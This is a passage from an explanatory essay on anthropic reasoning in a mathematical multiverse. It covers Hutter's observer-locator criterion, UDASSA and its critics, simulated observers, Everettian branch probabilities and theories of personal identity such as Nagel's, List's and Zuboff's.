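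Stoica suggests calculating what share of each structure's possible configurations contains observers, and checking whether that share is higher for structures like ours. He points out that this also needs a measure, because a structure can have infinitely many configurations. Another problem, he says, is that structures contain other structures. A large enough Game of Life could simulate a world with our laws, and the people in it would do the same experiments as we do and get the same results. Finding quantum mechanics in the laboratory therefore doesn't prove that we live outside a cellular automaton.

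The Great Programmer's own program is the extreme case of this problem. It is very short, and its output contains every computable universe and everyone in them. Suppose programs are weighted by length, with shorter programs weighing more, and every program counts if its output contains you somewhere. This program may then outweigh a separate program for our universe. Its output includes the lawful continuation of your life and all the lawless ones, so its weight does not favour any of them. To get a prediction, one has to weight places within a program's output as well as whole programs.

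## Adding the cost of locating the observer

To predict what you will see next, you need to know which part of reality you are in. In *A Complete Theory of Everything (will be subjective)*, the computer scientist Marcus Hutter (2009) argues that a theory containing everything predicts nothing until someone adds the observer's location. When he tests a theory, he therefore counts the instructions for finding the observer as part of it.

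### A perfect map with no location

Hutter compares people's pictures of the world over time. A small child takes itself to be the centre of everything and never has to ask where it is. Later it learns that it is one person among billions, on one of eight planets around one of a vast number of stars. Each larger picture explained more, but left open why the observer is this person, on this planet, near this star. Hutter thinks the better explanations were worth the new questions, but that one can go too far in enlarging the picture.

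Hutter's extreme example of what he calls a theory of nothing is the endless row of digits made by joining the whole numbers in binary (1, 10, 11, 100 and so on). If the entire history of our universe were coded as a string of bits, that string would appear somewhere in the row, so a very short program that prints the row would also print a perfect description of our world. But the row also contains every other history, including those that match ours until noon and then have a teacup turn into a pheasant. To use the row for prediction, we would have to know our position in it, and writing down that position takes about as many bits as writing down the history itself.

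The row has the same defect whether we call it a multiverse or a single universe in which everything happens somewhere. A large ordinary universe has this defect too, to a lesser degree, if conditions vary from region to region.

### Hutter's criterion

Hutter treats an observer's experience as one string of bits that grows with time, like the recording from a video camera. A complete theory then consists of two programs. The program q generates the world, and the program s, the locator, picks out the observer's experience from it. The locator has to cover what the observer can perceive as well as where the observer is. Among all the pairs that reproduce the experience so far without error, Hutter chooses the one with the smallest

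Length(q) + Length(s)

and runs it further to predict what comes next.

Suppose the laws of our world take 1,000 bits to specify, a locator for you takes 400, and your experience so far is 10^10 bits long. Suppose also that a program that runs all computable worlds takes 300 bits, and one that lists all strings takes 20.

| Theory | World program | Locator | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Our laws | 1,000 | 400 | 1,400 |
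| Our laws, with an exception at noon | 1,200 | 400 | 1,600 |
| All computable worlds | 300 | 1,400 | 1,700 |
| All strings | 20 | 10^10 | 10^10 + 20 |

The list of all strings has the shortest world program and by far the largest total. In the third row, the locator has to specify the program for our world (1,000 bits) and then your position in that world (400 bits). This deals with the Great Programmer, whose short program outputs every universe and so seemed to outweigh our own. When the locator's length is included, running every universe has a slightly larger total than running ours alone. A lawful future and a lawless one also need separate locators of different lengths.

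Computing your position in the list from the laws of physics would shorten the locator in the last row, but the locator would then contain the whole 1,400-bit description and the list would contribute nothing. More generally, moving an instruction from q to s leaves the total unchanged, so the criterion does not determine where the world ends and the observer begins. Hutter suggests that a substantial world program in the best pair might be taken as evidence for an objective reality, but that evidence is weak because instructions can move freely between the two programs.

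Hutter estimates that the locator takes only about 111 bits. If about 3 × 10^22 stars have ever existed, numbering them by age and giving the sun's number takes about 75 bits. Picking the earth out of eight planets takes 3 more, and picking one person out of 7 billion takes 33. He guesses that a program for known physics would run to about 20,000 characters, or perhaps a tenth of that in the most compact form, which is still some 16,000 bits. Because the locator is so short by comparison, a theory with a huge universe can have a shorter total description even if its laws are only slightly simpler. The same reasoning applies to earth-centred and sun-centred astronomy. The sun-centred model needs extra instructions to work out how the planets look from a moving earth, so it is better only if it saves more bits elsewhere than those instructions add, or makes fewer errors.

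These figures leave out the record of chance events, which takes |log₂ P| bits if the laws gave the outcomes a combined probability of P. Each toss of a fair coin adds one bit. The record can be enormous, but it adds the same number of bits to any two theories that give the outcomes the same probability.

Hutter justifies choosing the shortest pair partly by proving that we probably live in the simplest world that fits our observations, if all programs up to some great length are equally likely. This favors short programs in the same way as coin tosses do. But he assumes for simplicity that the observer sees the entire universe, so there is no locator. The proof therefore supports only the first term of his criterion, and for the second he has to assume that the locator is random in the same way. *Observer localization in multiverse theories* (Hutter 2011) describes locating the observer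 as "necessary and sufficient" for avoiding theories of nothing. That may be right, but a theory that makes definite predictions can still be wrong.

The locator introduces another way for the world to seem lawless. The laws might hold forever while the locator reads your brain up to some point and copies coin tosses from then on. Naming a moment in the history of the universe took about 200 bits, but this locator only has to name a position in your own experience, which takes about 33 bits if the experience is 10^10 bits long. If those 10^10 bits cover thirty years, each second of experience is about ten bits, and the chance of a break in the next second is roughly one in a billion, or less if we count the instruction to switch. That chance is small, but far larger than the 10^(−17) for an exception in the laws themselves.

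### UDASSA

Hutter selects a single best pair of programs. An older proposal, UDASSA ("universal distribution plus absolute self-selection assumption"), adds up all the programs that lead to an experience, and applies the sum to one moment at a time. The computer engineer Wei Dai first proposed it on the everything-list, an email group about theories on which everything exists, and the programmer Hal Finney set it out there in 2005. According to *UDASSA*, a page on Issa Rice's wiki, the researcher Paul Christiano seems to have reinvented it in 2011 and credited Dai once he learned of the earlier version.

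To apply the universal distribution, also called algorithmic probability, to an observer-moment, one imagines scanning a brain at an instant and coding its state as a string x in some standard format. The weight of that moment, m(x), is the sum of the weights of all programs that print x, where a program of L bits contributes 2^(−L).

Under the absolute self-selection assumption, you should then reason as if your present moment were drawn at random from all observer-moments, with probability proportional to m(x). No separate step assigns probabilities to worlds, which matter only because programs that generate them can go on to print moments like yours.

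Finney (2005), in *UD + ASSA*, suspects that most of the weight of a moment like ours comes from programs with two parts, one that generates a universe in which observers evolve and one that selects an observer from it. A program that spelled out a brain directly would have to contain all of its detail. Christiano (2011), in *Anthropics in a Tegmark Multiverse*, also describes his own experience in two parts, a law and a way to locate him in the system that obeys it. If they are right, UDASSA favours lawful worlds for the same reason as Hutter's criterion, although it starts from experiences rather than worlds.

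UDASSA has a clear advantage in an infinite universe. Infinitely many copies of an observer cannot all have equal weight, but under UDASSA the weights of all observer-moments add up to at most 1. UDASSA also reduces the problem of Boltzmann brains. At the rate Carroll estimates, a matching brain appears so rarely that specifying when it appears takes more than 10^66 bits. A longer future contains more of these brains, but also more moments from which the locator must pick them out, so their share of the total weight is always tiny.

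However, a locator could avoid specifying the time by finding an ordinary observer first and then searching the rest of history for the first exact duplicate. That might take only 20 bits more than finding the ordinary observer, which would give the duplicate about a millionth of the ordinary observer's weight. This is too little to seriously affect anyone's expectations, but it is vastly more than 2^(−10^66). The exact number of extra bits depends on the programming language.

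### Copies and crowds

Finney holds that a moment has more weight the more exact copies of it exist. If the universe contains 1,024 exact copies of you, each reached by a different 1,400-bit program, their total weight is 1,024 × 2^(−1,400), or 2^(−1,390), because 1,024 is 2^10. A single observer reached by a program 10 bits shorter would have the same weight.

Whether extra copies add weight depends on the condition "each reachable by a different program of that length". If the locator gives coordinates in space and time, the length of the address depends on the size of the universe and not on how many people live there, so extra copies add weight. If the locator instead numbers the observers and gives your number, each of 1,024 copies in an otherwise empty world needs 10 more bits than a single observer would. Each copy then has 1/1,024 of the single observer's weight, so the total stays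 the same.

*Problems with the Universal Distribution* (Finney 2005) uses a rule, which it credits to Dai, that gives each person less weight in a more crowded world. Each universe contributes weight to a moment equal to the universe's own weight multiplied by the fraction of its resources that the moment takes up. If a world's resources are divided equally among its people, each person in a world with a thousand times as many people gets a thousandth of the weight.

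The disagreement between the self-sampling and self-indication assumptions returns in the choice of how to locate observers. Suppose world S has 10 observers, who all see order, and world L has 1,000, of whom 10 see order. If the worlds are equally simple and equally large, locating observers by coordinates gives those who see order the same total weight in S as in L, as the self-indication assumption does. Locating them by number gives those in S a hundred times the total weight of those in L, as the self-sampling assumption does when the reference class includes everyone. We can't tell which assumption UDASSA matches until someone works out which kind of locator is shorter.

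Rice's page describes the same ambiguity in the Sleeping Beauty problem. Experimenters put Beauty to sleep and toss a fair coin. They wake her once if it lands heads and twice if it lands tails, and she cannot remember an earlier waking. Two ways of coding the wakings look reasonable, but they give different probabilities of heads. If all three possible wakings have descriptions of equal length, the probability is 1/3. If one bit gives the result of the toss and a second bit distinguishes the two wakings after tails, the probability is 1/2.

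Finney draws several predictions from the crowding rule. There should not be vastly more aliens than human beings, or vastly more people in the whole future than are alive today. The second prediction is the Doomsday argument again. We should also be surprised to find ourselves as miniaturised or greatly speeded-up minds, unless there are enough of them to make up for the resources that each one saves. Finally, there should not be vastly more conscious animals than people. Animals already outnumber us by a wide margin, so this prediction fails unless most of them are not conscious or have much less weight. The other predictions are hard to check, and all of them depend on the crowding rule, which would not follow if observers were located by coordinates.

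Quantum mechanics worried Finney more. On the many-worlds reading, a locator has to specify which branch to follow at every quantum event, which makes it enormously long and leaves any one observer with almost no weight. Finney considered, but did not find attractive, the possibility that the universe does not split and that a short pseudo-random program generates its apparently random events, so that everything was settled at the beginning.

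The difficulty looks smaller when a branching world is compared with one that never splits, because specifying one branch of a fair quantum coin toss takes one bit, and so does recording the result in the world that never splits. Each sequence of n tosses then has a weight of 2^(−n), but there are 2^n sequences, so their total weight is not reduced. Christiano points out that equally many descriptions of equal length locate the observer who saw heads and the one who saw tails, which gives the usual odds.

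On this view, we should see ten heads in a row no more often than chance predicts, although a critic objected that we should see such runs more often because they are simpler than jumbled sequences. A program that switches from chance to heads must specify where in your life the run begins. The switch saves at most ten bits for ten heads, but specifying one point among the 10^10 bits of your experience takes about 33. Only a much longer run would make the program shorter overall, and by then anyone would begin to doubt that the coin was fair.

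### Locations that are easy to describe

Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher who examined UDASSA at length in 2021, objects that it gives more weight to some people than others for reasons that have nothing to do with them. Someone near an unusual landmark, or living at a time with a short description, is easier to locate than an identical person elsewhere. Under UDASSA, each of them should therefore believe they are probably the one near the landmark.

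In Carlsmith's example, God creates a million identical people in numbered rooms. Carlsmith uses a computer on which each extra binary digit cuts a program's weight to a third, and a locator that states the room number. The number 2 has one more binary digit than 1, so the person in room 1 has three times the weight of the person in room 2. The number 10 is 1010 in binary, which is three digits longer than 1, so the person in room 1 has 27 times the weight of the person in room 10.

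Suppose that you wake once in room 1 and once in room 2, with no memory of the other waking. On these weights, you should be 75 per cent confident that you are in room 1. At each waking, someone offers you a bet that wins $30 if you are in room 1 and loses $70 if you are in room 2. The bet seems worth $5 on average, since 0.75 × 30 − 0.25 × 70 = 5. You reason the same way both times, so you accept both bets and lose $40 in total. Carlsmith does not believe that anyone making such bets should expect to profit.

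A defender can reply that stating the room number in its shortest form is only one way to find a person. Another locator could read 20 random bits as a room number, which gives a million rooms equal weight, and UDASSA adds up the contributions of all locators. LessWrong's *UDASSA* argues more generally that the view's weights stay within a bounded ratio of those given by any other sampling rule, and that the bound depends only on how complicated the other rule is. But if a program for the equal-weight rule takes 30 bits, the bound is a factor of about a billion, which is too loose to help someone decide on a bet at odds of seven to three.

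The better defence is that some inequality is unavoidable. With infinitely many people, the weights must shrink along any list of them, so almost any workable rule will favour some people over others just like them. Carlsmith accepts this as an attraction of UDASSA. But this defence does not explain why the inequality should follow program length, or why it should appear when there are only two rooms.

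He also doubts that anyone knows what the view implies. In one of his cases, ten people stand in rooms numbered with primes from left to right, and their hats get larger from right to left. Who is easiest to locate depends on whether the shortest locator uses the numbers, the hats or something nobody has thought of. No one has shown, either, that the shortest program for an experience has separate parts for the world and the locator. If it mixes them, one can't hold the laws fixed and compare only the locators, as the calculations above do.

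UDASSA also raises the question of why you are an observer at all, because its formula favours things that are easy to pick out. A particle is far easier to pick out of a universe than a brain is, and the number 3 is easier still. Finney admits that his principle seems to suggest you might be a table or the number 3, and replies that we should compare ourselves only with things of a similar nature and complexity. This is a reference class, with the same uncertainty about where to draw its boundaries. Carlsmith grants that rival rules also assume we are observers. But the assumption is more damaging to UDASSA, which was meant to assign weights to everything by one formula and now has to exclude most of what that formula favours.

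### Simulated observers

The standard format in which UDASSA codes an observer-moment creates a problem because it may favor simulated minds over living ones. A simulated mind may already exist as a block of digits in a computer's memory, so a locator might only have to find the block and copy it. To read a living brain, the locator needs instructions for turning cells and chemical signals into digits. If those instructions take 1,000 more bits than finding the computer, the simulated version of you has 2^1,000 times the weight of the living one. UDASSA would then imply that you are almost certainly in a simulation, even if only one simulation exists.

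This matters for stability because whoever runs a simulation can stop or alter it. The physical laws outside it could hold while the teacup inside turned into a pheasant. In *Probabilities are not the right concept*, Matolcsi argues that most ways of understanding probability make it hard to avoid concluding that we are probably in a simulation, which leads to strange predictions about the future. A commenter on the essay replies that an unintuitive result does not refute the weights that produce it, and that a rational person may have to take such worlds into account.

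Some defenders of UDASSA say that simulations have less weight, not more. To reach a simulated experience, a program has to locate the computer in the universe, then the simulated brain in the computer, then the experience in that brain. An ordinary brain needs one step fewer. If many simulations run side by side, the program also has to specify which one. But the weight depends on the total length of the instructions, and two short steps can take fewer bits than one long one. Nobody has written either locator, so the worry and the reply both rest on guesses.

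Christiano considers how a computer's thickness affects the weight of the mind it runs. Suppose a computer two atoms thick simulates you, and an engineer could slice it into two working computers, each one atom thick. It is hard to say when during the slicing one mind would become two. Christiano answers that the locator can already point to either layer before the slicing, so the mind on the thick computer has twice the weight of a mind on a thin one, and slicing leaves the total weight unchanged.

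Dai replied with a thought experiment in which you live on the thick computer and its owner lets you choose between being moved to a thin one and a coin toss that shuts you down if it lands heads. On Christiano's account, both options halve your expected weight, so you should be indifferent between them. Few people would be indifferent, because they would not notice the move. A locator that identifies the pattern of the computation and ignores the thickness of the material could avoid this result, but it would have to be shown to be shorter than one that depends on thickness.

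### What a copy should expect next

Dai also pointed out that UDASSA gives weights to moments but does not connect them into lives. Suppose that someone copies you at time 0 and copies the copy at time 1, so that at time 2 there are three people, the original and two copies. Before any copying, your probability of ending up as the original is 1/2 if you split your expectation equally at each copying, with 1/4 for each copy, or 1/3 if you give the three people at the end equal weight.

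UDASSA can assign weights to all three moments at time 2. If the weights are equal, a random draw from those moments has a one-in-three chance of picking the original. But this is not the chance that you, at time 0, will become the original, because the theory doesn't identify any of the three moments as your future. According to Dai, in the pure form of the view there is no such thing as "remaining me" or "becoming my copy".

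The teacup raises the same difficulty without any copying. Among all the moments that contain a memory of a cup on the table a second ago, UDASSA can give far more weight to those in which the observer still sees a cup than to those in which the observer sees a pheasant. A person with such a memory should therefore not be surprised to see a cup. But predicting what the earlier person will see requires the further assumption that they will experience the later moments in proportion to their weights. Finney makes this assumption when he says that someone facing a high-weight future and a low-weight one should expect the high-weight one. The assumption is natural, but it goes beyond treating the current moment as a random draw from all moments.

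Hutter's version partly avoids the objection because his locator picks out a whole history of experience, so each continuation includes the past. His locators still have to follow someone through the copying. A locator that records a choice at each split favours the answer 1/2, and one that numbers the people at the end favours 1/3. The basic quantity in Müller's theory is the chance that an observer passes from one state to the next.

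### Why Dai gave the view up

Dai had abandoned UDASSA by 2007, when he explained why in two posts that he later collected in *“UDT2” and “against UD+ASSA”*. In his main example, a mad scientist has uploaded your mind to a computer you cannot escape. The scientist rolls a fair ten-sided die and, if it lands on 0, makes 90 duplicates of you. He then asks you to guess whether it landed on 0, and any duplicates are certain to give the same answer as you. If you are right, he will support your family.

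The ten results are like ten equally weighted universes. One contains 91 copies of you and the other nine contain one each, so if all 100 copies have equal weight, you should be 91 per cent confident that the die landed on 0. Yet Dai would answer "no", because that secures support for the family in nine universes, while "yes" secures it in only one. He concluded that the weight of the outcomes one cares about matters to a decision, not the weight of one's own observer-moment. The two weights correspond in ordinary life, where nobody can copy minds.

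One commenter replied that picking out one of the duplicates takes about log₂(90) extra bits, which would bring the probability of a 0 back to 0.1. This works if the locator numbers the copies, but not if it finds them by coordinates. Another commenter argued that 91 per cent can be the right degree of confidence even though "no" is the right answer, because the family receives the money once per universe, not once per copy. That seems correct, and if so, UDASSA can still be used as a rule for belief. But it does not help anyone who wanted to use the weights to make decisions, the use that interested Dai.

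His other reasons concern the weights themselves. He could not imagine what would justify choosing one universal computer as the standard for reality. Finney saw the same problem and could only hope that a natural choice would someday become obvious.

Dai also came to think that computable structures are a small part of mathematics. No computer can tell, for every program, whether it will ever stop, and UDASSA gives zero weight to any world containing a device that can, so no evidence could persuade someone who accepts UDASSA that such a device exists. Dai feared that people would build this view into an AI, which would then be unable to recognise anything uncomputable, whatever it observed. He tried weighting structures by the length of their descriptions in set theory, which covers much more of mathematics. But he then had to choose a set theory, and this approach would still leave out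 a device that could settle every question about sets.

Without a random draw from observer-moments, there is no need for an objective measure. Dai suggested that the weights could instead be subjective and represent how much a person cares about each outcome.

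## Why an observer takes itself to be one

Any rule that gives weights to observers, whether the weights are objective or express what someone cares about, needs a way to tell one observer from another. A mathematical structure has no labels that do this, yet each of us feels like one being in one place. Three facts lie behind that feeling:

- Boundedness: a person's experience covers very little of the structure that contains them.
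- Isolation: a person never meets their duplicates, even if many exist.
- Identity: of all the observers there are, this one is me.

Only part of this follows from the mathematical universe hypothesis alone. By the nature of a structure, separate structures cannot interact. Explaining boundedness also requires an assumption about which patterns have experiences. As for identity, the hypothesis allows no extra fact about who I am, so its supporters have to explain why there seems to be one.

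### Boundedness: the observer as a small pattern

An observer in Tegmark's Newtonian world is a bundle of particle paths that is thick only compared with the path of a single particle. The most distant objects we can see are about 4 × 10^26 metres away (Tegmark 2009, *Many Worlds in Context*). A human body fills less than one part in 10^81 of a sphere with that radius.

The bundle also receives little information from outside. When light from a star reaches an observer's eyes, it changes the pattern inside the bundle, and the observer sees the star. Events that don't change the pattern don't affect the observer's experience. You don't feel your neighbour's headache, because no nerves run from their head to yours.

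Physical theories normally come with instructions in words that connect the equations to what people observe. Tegmark thinks these instructions are redundant in principle and wants to derive the inside view from the structure alone. Someone who knew the position of every atom in a car could eventually work out how it runs and write the owner's manual. But a manual only has to describe what the car does. Working out what an observer perceives also requires assuming that some kinds of information processing come with experience. Tegmark assumes this when he describes the processes in the bundle as giving rise to self-awareness. If he is right, an observer's experience is bounded, because it extends only as far as the processing does.

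It is less clear exactly where one observer's processing ends. Surgeons sometimes treat epilepsy by cutting the corpus callosum, the nerve fibres that connect the two halves of the brain. In *One Self*, the philosopher Zuboff (1990) describes experiments in which researchers showed these patients a word, such as "spoon", that reached only the right half of the brain. The patients said they had seen nothing, because the left half normally handles speech. They then used their left hand, which the right half controls, to pick out the correct object from several hidden from view.

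Even with a complete description of every signal that passes between a brain's parts, someone still has to decide how much communication makes one observer. One skull might now seem to contain two observers. But damage can also cut the brain's visual areas off from its speech centre. Patients with this damage may say they are blind while using their eyes to walk around and handle things, and hardly anyone would count them as two people.

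### Wolfram's bounded observers

In *Observer Theory*, the computer scientist Stephen Wolfram goes further and argues that observers' limits determine even the most fundamental laws they find. He starts from the ruliad, his name for a single object that combines the results of all possible computations. It resembles the computable version of Level IV, except that everything in it is connected.

In Wolfram's view, observing means treating many different states as the same. A piston measures the pressure of a gas this way. Many molecules hit it, but the forces holding it together are much stronger than those between the gas molecules, so it moves as one object and responds only to their total push. He thinks minds have to simplify too, because much of the world is computationally irreducible, meaning that the only way to find out what a system will do is to work through every step. A mind with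 limited computing power cannot do this, so it treats the details as random and follows the averages.

He adds that observers believe they persist through time, even though different "atoms of space" make them up at each moment. He thinks his project can use this belief and observers' limited computation to derive general relativity, quantum mechanics and the second law of thermodynamics, under which disorder tends to increase.

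Wolfram explains our experience of a single history in the same way. The rules of a computation can often apply in several orders, so its history branches, and branches merge again when they reach the same state. Observers are large enough to span an immense number of branches. They perceive only the average of these branches and take it for a single history, much as the piston averages over molecules.

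This account has trouble explaining the observer itself. In the ruliad, observers persist because they treat the successive patterns that make them up as the same, but something must already persist to do this. Wolfram admits that this is "on the face of it circular" and needs a further assumption. Appealing to observers' limited computation leads to the same difficulty, since treating two states as the same requires a standard of sameness. Wolfram suggests that observers' size may help, because they contain enough elements for stable averages to form but still occupy only a tiny part of the ruliad. That may be true, but he has to add it as another fact about observers like us.

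Wolfram's theory may explain which laws observers like us will find, given that such observers exist, but not why those laws will hold tomorrow. People in a world that becomes lawless at noon still have limited computing power and believe in their own persistence until then. The pressure on a piston is steady because each molecule contributes according to its momentum, but an average over lawful and lawless computations depends on the weight given to each. Evolution may have made it useful for us to think of ourselves as single and lasting, but it could only do so in a world that was already fairly stable.

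### Isolation: why duplicates never meet

Interaction is a relation, so if something in one structure affected something in another, the two structures would be parts of a single larger one. Separate structures therefore cannot interact, and this part of their isolation needs no further assumption.

A single structure can still contain many duplicates of you. In an infinite space, distance keeps them apart. But another structure matches our world until noon, when an exact copy of you walks into the room. We can construct it in the same way as the structure in which a teacup turns into a pheasant. If all structures exist, some people do meet their duplicates, and we can only hope to show that this is rare, which requires assigning weights to structures. Weighting by simplicity would make such meetings rare, just as it would for teacups turning into pheasants, because the exception takes extra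 bits to describe.

Someone who met their duplicate would still feel like one person. Tegmark imagines that doctors sedate you, make a perfect clone, and let the two of you wake in identical rooms with 0 or 1 on the outside of the door. Each of you goes out and reads a number that seems random. If the doctors repeat this until 1,024 people are in rooms with ten-digit binary numbers, 912 of them, or 89 per cent, will find between three and seven ones on their door. To most of them, the number looks like the result of ten coin tosses, although nothing happened by chance. If they then meet in the corridor and compare numbers, each still sees the corridor through one pair of eyes. Isolation explains why we have never noticed any duplicates, but each duplicate's experience feels like the only one because each duplicate is bounded.

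Quantum branches are an intermediate case, because they belong to one structure and can in principle affect each other. Wallace (2026), in *The Case for the Everett Multiverse*, argues that quantum mechanics as physicists now use it implies such branches, and acknowledges that this is controversial. The evidence that different parts of a wave function can affect each other comes from experiments such as firing atoms at a barrier with two slits. Let ψ₁ and ψ₂ be the parts of an atom's wave function that pass through each slit. The probability of finding the atom at a given point on a screen behind the barrier is then

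|ψ₁ + ψ₂|² = |ψ₁|² + |ψ₂|² + 2 Re(ψ₁\*ψ₂)

The values of a wave function are complex numbers. The star means the complex conjugate, and Re means the real part. The last term is interference. It can make the atom's probability of arriving higher or lower than the sum of the two slits' separate contributions.

Now suppose that the surroundings record which slit the atom went through, and end up in state E₁ or E₂ accordingly. The probability becomes

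|ψ₁|² + |ψ₂|² + 2 Re(ψ₁\*ψ₂⟨E₁|E₂⟩)

The factor ⟨E₁|E₂⟩ measures how much the two states of the surroundings overlap. It is 1 if they are identical and 0 if they are perfectly distinguishable. At 0 the interference disappears, and each part of the wave function develops as if the other were not there. This process is called decoherence. Sebens and Carroll (2014) point out in *Self-Locating Uncertainty and the Origin of Probability in Everettian Quantum Mechanics* that it takes less than 10^(−20) seconds in a realistic measuring device at room temperature. Anyone who reads the device becomes part of the record, so the versions of that person on different branches can no longer detect each other. Unlike the isolation between structures, this isolation is approximate and depends on the laws of physics.

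### Knowing everything except which branch

A brain needs tens of milliseconds to process a thought, far longer than decoherence takes. Sebens and Carroll use this gap to explain how someone can know the state of the whole universe and still be uncertain. Suppose a device has measured whether a particle's spin is up or down, but Alice has not yet looked at the result. There is now a copy of her on each branch. Even if she knows the entire wave function, she does not know whether she is on the "up" branch or the "down" branch.

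If the two branches have equal amplitudes (the numbers whose squares give quantum probabilities), it seems natural to give each a probability of 1/2. But counting branches is the wrong way to get this answer. Suppose another device then measures a second particle, but only on the branch where the first result was "up", and that branch splits in two. Only one branch in three now has "down", so counting would lower the probability of "down" to 1/3. The second measurement has done nothing to Alice or her detector, and standard quantum mechanics still gives 1/2.

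Sebens and Carroll therefore replace counting with the principle that events elsewhere make no difference to these probabilities, as long as they leave every system in which Alice might find herself unchanged. To see how this leads to 1/2, imagine two detectors and two branches with equal amplitudes:

| | One branch | Other branch |
|---|---|---|
| Original wiring | heart, club | diamond, spade |
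| Second detector rewired | heart, spade | diamond, club |

Rewiring the second detector does not affect the first, so the probability of a heart must stay the same. Considered alone, the second detector has the same two equally weighted states as before, so the probability of a spade must stay the same too. The spade is on the diamond branch with the original wiring and on the heart branch after the change, so the two branches must have equal probability, 1/2 each. Sebens and Carroll extend the argument to unequal amplitudes and recover the Born rule, the standard rule that probabilities are squared amplitudes.

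This argument relies on the wave function's amplitudes. The structures at Level IV share no wave function, so they have no amplitudes relative to one another, and the argument cannot be used to weight them.

The case also shows how hard it can be to say how many observers there are. Before Alice looks, one can write the state in either of two ways:

Alice × (up + down) = Alice × up + Alice × down

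The left side of the equation suggests one Alice in a world that has branched around her, and the right side suggests two identical Alices. The two sides are mathematically equal, so the wave function does not settle which description is right. Sebens and Carroll choose the second and accept that quantum events in the Andromeda galaxy constantly split people on Earth. Other physicists and philosophers choose the first.

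### Identity: why this one is me

The philosopher Thomas Nagel imagined a complete description of the world that avoids words such as "I" and "now". It would cover everyone's thoughts and feelings, including Nagel's, but would seem to leave out the fact that *he* is Thomas Nagel. *A quadrilemma for theories of consciousness* (List, 2023) discusses this passage and what the philosopher Benj Hellie calls the "vertiginous question" of why I am having these experiences and not someone else's.

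Perhaps there is nothing further to explain. When Nagel says "I am in pain", he may be stating the same fact that others state by saying "Nagel is in pain", but in a way that only he can. The word "me" would then work like "actual" in Lewis's theory.

This answer fits the mathematical universe hypothesis best. The elements of a structure have no properties beyond their relations, and sometimes those relations do not distinguish between them. For example, in addition with only the numbers 0, 1 and 2, where counting returns to 0 after 2, every sum stays true if 1 and 2 are swapped throughout. If a symmetry of this kind swapped two observers, everything true of one within the structure would be true of the other. Any fact about which of them was me would have to lie outside the structure, and according to the hypothesis there is nothing outside it.

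The main objection is that people seem to learn something when they find out who or where they are. One of Tegmark's clones could know the position of every atom in the hospital and still not know the number on their door. When they step outside and read it, they appear to learn a fact that the complete description left out. A defender can reply that they have only found a new way to represent a fact they already knew, like a traveller who finds out which point on a map is "here". If so, nothing is missing from the description, but before opening the door the clone still has to decide what number to expect.

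Another answer is that I am one of the copies and do not know which. The philosopher Adam Elga illustrates this with Dr Evil, who learns at his base on the moon that philosophers on earth have made a perfect duplicate of him and the base. Elga argues that he should now be only 50 per cent confident that he is on the moon. The two men are in different places, so "I am on the moon" is true for only one of them.

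This works well for Dr Evil, but it requires a definite set of copies. In Alice's case there may be one Alice or two, depending on how one describes the wave function. Müller goes further and denies that an observer is any particular one of its copies. The answer also does little to explain why any of the copies is me. Sebens and Carroll decline to speculate about whether Alice's later copies are the same person as the Alice who set up the experiment, because to assign probabilities they need only assume that each copy can wonder which branch it is on.

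### Facts that only one person can state

A third answer is that Nagel's description really does leave something out, because some facts are irreducibly first-personal. List shows that this conflicts with other things most people believe. He considers four claims:

- First-person realism: for every conscious subject, there are first-personal facts, such as the fact that I am in this conscious state.
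- Non-solipsism: more than one conscious subject is real.
- Non-fragmentation: all the facts of a world can hold together.
- One world: reality consists of a single world.

Suppose that my complete conscious state is X and yours is Y. If first-person realism is true and we are both real, then "I am in state X" and "I am in state Y" both express facts. If there is only one world and it is not fragmented, both facts must hold in that world. The third-personal facts "Christian is in X" and "his reader is in Y" are compatible, but no single subject can be in both states. The four assumptions therefore conflict, but any three are consistent, so giving up one is enough.

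| Claim given up | Resulting view | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| First-person realism | All facts are impersonal | "I am this person" adds no fact to a full description |
| Non-solipsism | Only my experiences are present | Other people lack something that I have |
| Non-fragmentation | One world contains incompatible facts | The world is incoherent |
| One world | Each subject has a world centred on them | There is no single world that contains all the facts |

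List tentatively prefers to give up the claim that there is only one world. He represents each subject's world as a pair ⟨w, p⟩, where w contains all the impersonal facts and p is the subject's perspective on them. On this view, all these centred worlds are real, but only one is present to each subject.

A believer in the mathematical universe cannot easily accept a fragmented world, since Tegmark takes mathematical existence to mean freedom from contradiction. Centred worlds look more promising, because if every structure exists, then for each structure that contains observers there is another that differs only by an extra label on one observer. But the label would be an impersonal fact, which a mathematician could read from outside. It would make no difference to the observer's thoughts, and the observer could still ask which labelled structure was theirs.

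List's own theory faces a similar objection. He says that my centred world is present to me and yours is present to you. Everyone can say the same, so this does not explain why this world is the one present to me. List argues that first-personal facts cannot reduce to third-personal ones because only first-personal facts change with perspective. But "it is raining here" can also be true in one town and false in the next, and nobody concludes that the weather includes anything beyond how much rain falls in each place. To show that "I" is different, one must already believe that a change of perspective changes the facts and not only which sentences are true.

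### One subject for all experience

Zuboff gives a more radical answer, that all experience belongs to a single subject. He begins with two exactly similar brains at opposite ends of a table, one of them yours, both receiving the same stimulation. A scientist swaps matching quarters of the brains, one pair at a time, and after each swap you still seem to be at your end of the table. But after the last swap, all the material of your original brain is at the other end. If the scientist had instead carried your whole brain there, you would have seemed to move with it.

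Zuboff doubts that this difference in history could determine where you are. He concludes that there was only one experience and one subject all along, present in both brains, just as two printed copies of *Huckleberry Finn* contain a single novel. (If exact copies share one experience, this also affects how much weight they should have.)

He then argues that the experiences need not be alike. Suppose you could numb the connection between the halves of your brain for an evening, so that one half listens to a concert while the other studies for an exam. Either half could have continued your life if a stroke had destroyed the other, so it would be arbitrary to say that you were in only one of them. Zuboff thinks you would have both experiences, though each would falsely seem to be the only one. He says an experience is mine only because of its immediacy, the first-personal way it appears to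 whoever has it. All experience has this quality, so all experience is mine. I seem to be one person among many only because separate nervous systems do not share their contents.

Zuboff's other argument is statistical. About 200 million sperm cells compete at each conception. On the ordinary view of personal identity, you would not exist if a different one had fertilised the egg at your conception or at either of your parents'. The odds against all three results are about 8 × 10^24 to 1, before counting earlier ancestors. If any conscious being would have been you, your existence required no such luck. Zuboff compares this to waking in a hotel where the organisers either woke every guest or woke only those whose coin tosses matched an extremely unlikely pattern. A guest who wakes should conclude that the organisers probably woke everyone.

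A short version of the argument on LessWrong, *A brief proof that you are every conscious thing*, drew two good objections. One commenter pointed out that it depends on applying the self-indication assumption to people who might have existed but never did. Another observed that a man named Joe comes from the same conception on either view of identity, so Joe's existence cannot favour one view over the other. Unlike people who were never conceived, the guests in the hotel exist before anyone tosses a coin. The argument is weaker still if all mathematical structures exist, because every possible result of every conception then occurs in some structure, so the ordinary view would also make your existence certain.

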